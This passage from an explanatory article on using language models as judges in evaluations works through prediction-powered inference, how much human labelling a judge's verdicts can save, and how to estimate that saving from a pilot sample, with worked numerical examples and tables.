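All twelve values are below two, but sampling error leaves some doubt about the largest, which is for Gemma 4 31B judging Qwen 2.5 in math. Its rough 95% interval is 1.55 to 2.33.

The theorem's condition holds for both judges of Gemma 3's biology answers, where the limit, 2b, is 1.53. The mirrored version holds for Mistral Large in law, with limits of 1.33 and 1.38. All the other judges agree with the truth more often than a judge that gives every answer the same verdict, so neither version's limit applies.

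The biology result shows that the condition depends little on which model is newer. Gemma 4 31B is larger and newer than Gemma 3 12B, and from the same family, but its verdicts matched the answer key on only 67% of Gemma 3's biology answers. It rejected a quarter of the right answers and accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Accepting every answer would have given 77% agreement.

### Why realized savings are smaller

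Fiedler also ran tuned PPI on labeled samples, so a realized saving can be compared with its limit. For Gemma 3's math answers, with Gemma 4 31B as judge, about 430 labels and 860 further verdicts gave a 95% confidence interval from 0.707 to 0.779. The labels alone would have given an interval about 0.083 wide instead of 0.072, so the realized τ was about 1.33, compared with the limit of 1.63 in the table. Nearly all of the difference is due to the number of verdicts. With two further verdicts per label, only two-thirds of ρ² counts toward the saving, and the formula predicts 1.35.

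More verdicts remove this loss, usually at little cost. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of the top four results of a product search were relevant, using 30 queries labeled by people and 60,000 labeled by Claude 3 Sonnet. The judge reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 percentage points, a realized τ of about 1.6. The smaller Claude 3 Haiku reduced it to 3.86, a τ of about 1.3. The factor-of-two theorem does not cover this case because each query's score is graded.

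Sonnet's verdicts cost $946 and added as much precision as about 18 more labeled queries, or roughly $51 for each. But Divekar found that 3,000 verdicts, 100 for each label, gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. If the cost is proportional to the number of verdicts, using 3,000 would reduce it to less than $3 for each labeled query replaced.

Having to estimate the weight from the labels also reduces the savings. If labels and verdicts are jointly normal and verdicts are unlimited, this estimation multiplies the variance by (n−2)/(n−3) for n labels, which adds 8% with 15 labels and 1% with 100. The loss is greater for yes-or-no verdicts when rejections are rare. In the worked example (b = 0.9, p = 0.9, q = 0.8), the judge rejects 17% of the answers, so a sample of 15 contains only two or three rejections on average, and 6% of samples contain none. Even excluding those samples, τ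 is only about 1.2 with 15 labels. It rises to about 1.3 with 50 labels and 1.4 with 100, and its limit is 1.45.

Software can reduce this loss but cannot eliminate it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* introduces evalstats, a package that pulls the estimated weight toward a more stable value when labels are few. The package does not report results with fewer than 15 labels, partly because earlier research found that PPI sometimes does worse than the labels alone when there are very few of them.

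The paper's estimate that a judge with ρ² = 0.4 multiplies the effective number of human labels by about 1.5 comes from simulations that include these losses. The limit at that correlation is 1.67. The formula for a finite number of verdicts gives 1.47 if 200 of 1,000 items have labels and 1.61 if 50 do, so the limited pool of verdicts could account for much of the gap. The simulations set the judges' correlation, so they don't show how many real judges reach 0.4. Of the twelve combinations in Fiedler's data, only Gemma 4 31B judging Qwen 2.5 in math does.

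A noisy correction can also make a nearly correct ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by their win rates in 100 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data. With GPT-4.1 as judge and a tenth of the comparisons used as labels, the raw verdicts ranked all six correctly in 86% of splits, but the Rogan–Gladen correction did so in only 46%. With 40% of the comparisons used as labels, the correction succeeded in 75% of splits and the raw verdicts in 61%. The correction also helped weaker judges when a tenth of the comparisons were used as labels. For example, Gemini 3 Flash's raw verdicts never produced the correct order, but its corrected verdicts did in 37% of splits. Tuned PPI would probably have harmed GPT-4.1's ranking less, since it gives little weight to verdicts that would add noise.

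### How many labels an evaluation needs

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* calculates that 65 human reviews can match the precision of 200 human reviews used alone if a judge with ρ² = 0.70 grades 2,000 answers. If the judge grades only 400 answers, about 92 human reviews are needed. At least 60 are needed however many answers this judge grades.

These figures assume a correlation much higher than any in Fiedler's data. The next table repeats the calculation for 2,000 graded answers, using three correlations from that data.

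| Judge and task | ρ² | Labels needed instead of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* | 0.70 | 65 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Qwen 2.5, math | 0.46 | 114 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Gemma 3, math | 0.39 | 128 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Gemma 3, biology | 0.03 | 195 |

If a judge is reliable on some kinds of answer and poor on others, an evaluator can reduce the total number of labels further by collecting a larger share of them where the judge is poor. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* estimates that this saves up to 12.9% of labels when ρ² is 0.8 for one group of answers and 0.1 for the other, but only about 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3.

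### Checking a judge with a pilot sample

An evaluator can estimate τ before paying for a full set of labels. Suppose experts label 100 randomly chosen answers, and the results happen to match the proportions of the worked example:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Wrong answers | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The experts confirm 8 of the judge's 17 rejections, or 47%. If the true rate of correct rejections is at most one half, and accepted answers are usually right, the ceiling on label savings is 2b, here about 1.8. But with only 17 rejections, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 26% to 69%, so the pilot can't show whether the factor-of-two limit applies.

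**Estimate the correlation.** For a table of yes-or-no results, the correlation is the product of the two counts on which judge and experts agree, minus the product of the two on which they disagree, divided by the square root of the product of the four totals:

ρ = (81 × 8 − 9 × 2) / √(90 × 10 × 83 × 17) ≈ 0.56.

This gives ρ² ≈ 0.31 and a τ of 1.45 with unlimited verdicts.

**Calculate an interval.** The usual textbook interval for a correlation assumes normal data and would be too narrow here. A better one starts by standardizing the scores and verdicts, which means subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation. Call the results u and v. Each answer then contributes

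d = uv − (ρ/2)(u² + v²),

and the standard error of ρ is the square root of the sum of all the d², divided by the number of answers.

| Kind of answer | Count | d | Count × d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 81 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Right, rejected | 9 | −2.13 | 40.9 |
| Wrong, accepted | 2 | −3.93 | 30.9 |
| Wrong, rejected | 8 | 2.75 | 60.4 |

The last column adds up to about 132.6, so the standard error is √132.6/100, or 0.115. The 95% interval is 0.56 ± 0.23 for ρ, or 0.11 to 0.62 for ρ².

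Converted to τ, the interval runs from 1.13 to 2.60 with unlimited verdicts. With 500 labels and 4,500 further verdicts, the evaluator has to multiply each ρ² by 0.9 before converting, and the range becomes 1.11 to 2.24, with a best estimate of 1.39.

The interval is wide because the standard error depends almost entirely on 19 of the 100 pilot answers, those that were wrong or that the judge rejected. If the judge had rejected one of the two wrong answers that it accepted, the estimate of τ would be 1.64 instead of 1.45. If it had accepted one more wrong answer, the estimate would be 1.32. With such small counts the interval is only approximate. An evaluator can check it by bootstrapping, which means drawing 100 answers from the pilot with replacement, recalculating ρ², and repeating this several thousand times.

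A pilot can also make a judge look too good if it contains no wrong acceptances, because the estimate of q is then exactly 1. Lee and colleagues guard against this in their pilots by adding one success and one failure to each count before estimating p and q. In this example, the adjustment changes the estimate of q from 8/10 to 9/12 and that of p from 81/90 to 82/92. With b still at 0.9, τ falls from 1.45 to 1.35.

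If the proportions stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 230 labels to rule out a τ of two at the 95% level. With 500 labels, the interval for τ would be 1.27 to 1.77. The best estimate from the pilot is that 355 labels would match the precision of 500 plain labels from a pool of 5,000 answers, but the pilot is consistent with anything from about 205 to 450. An evaluator who must reach that precision should budget for 450. The 100 pilot labels count toward the total because they are a random sample of the same answers.

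The estimate applies only to the model and the kind of question in the pilot. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the replies, where 1 is perfect agreement. Changing only the evaluated model can have as large an effect. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, a pilot on Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions would have given an estimated τ of about 1.65, but the judge was almost useless on Gemma 3's answers to the same questions.
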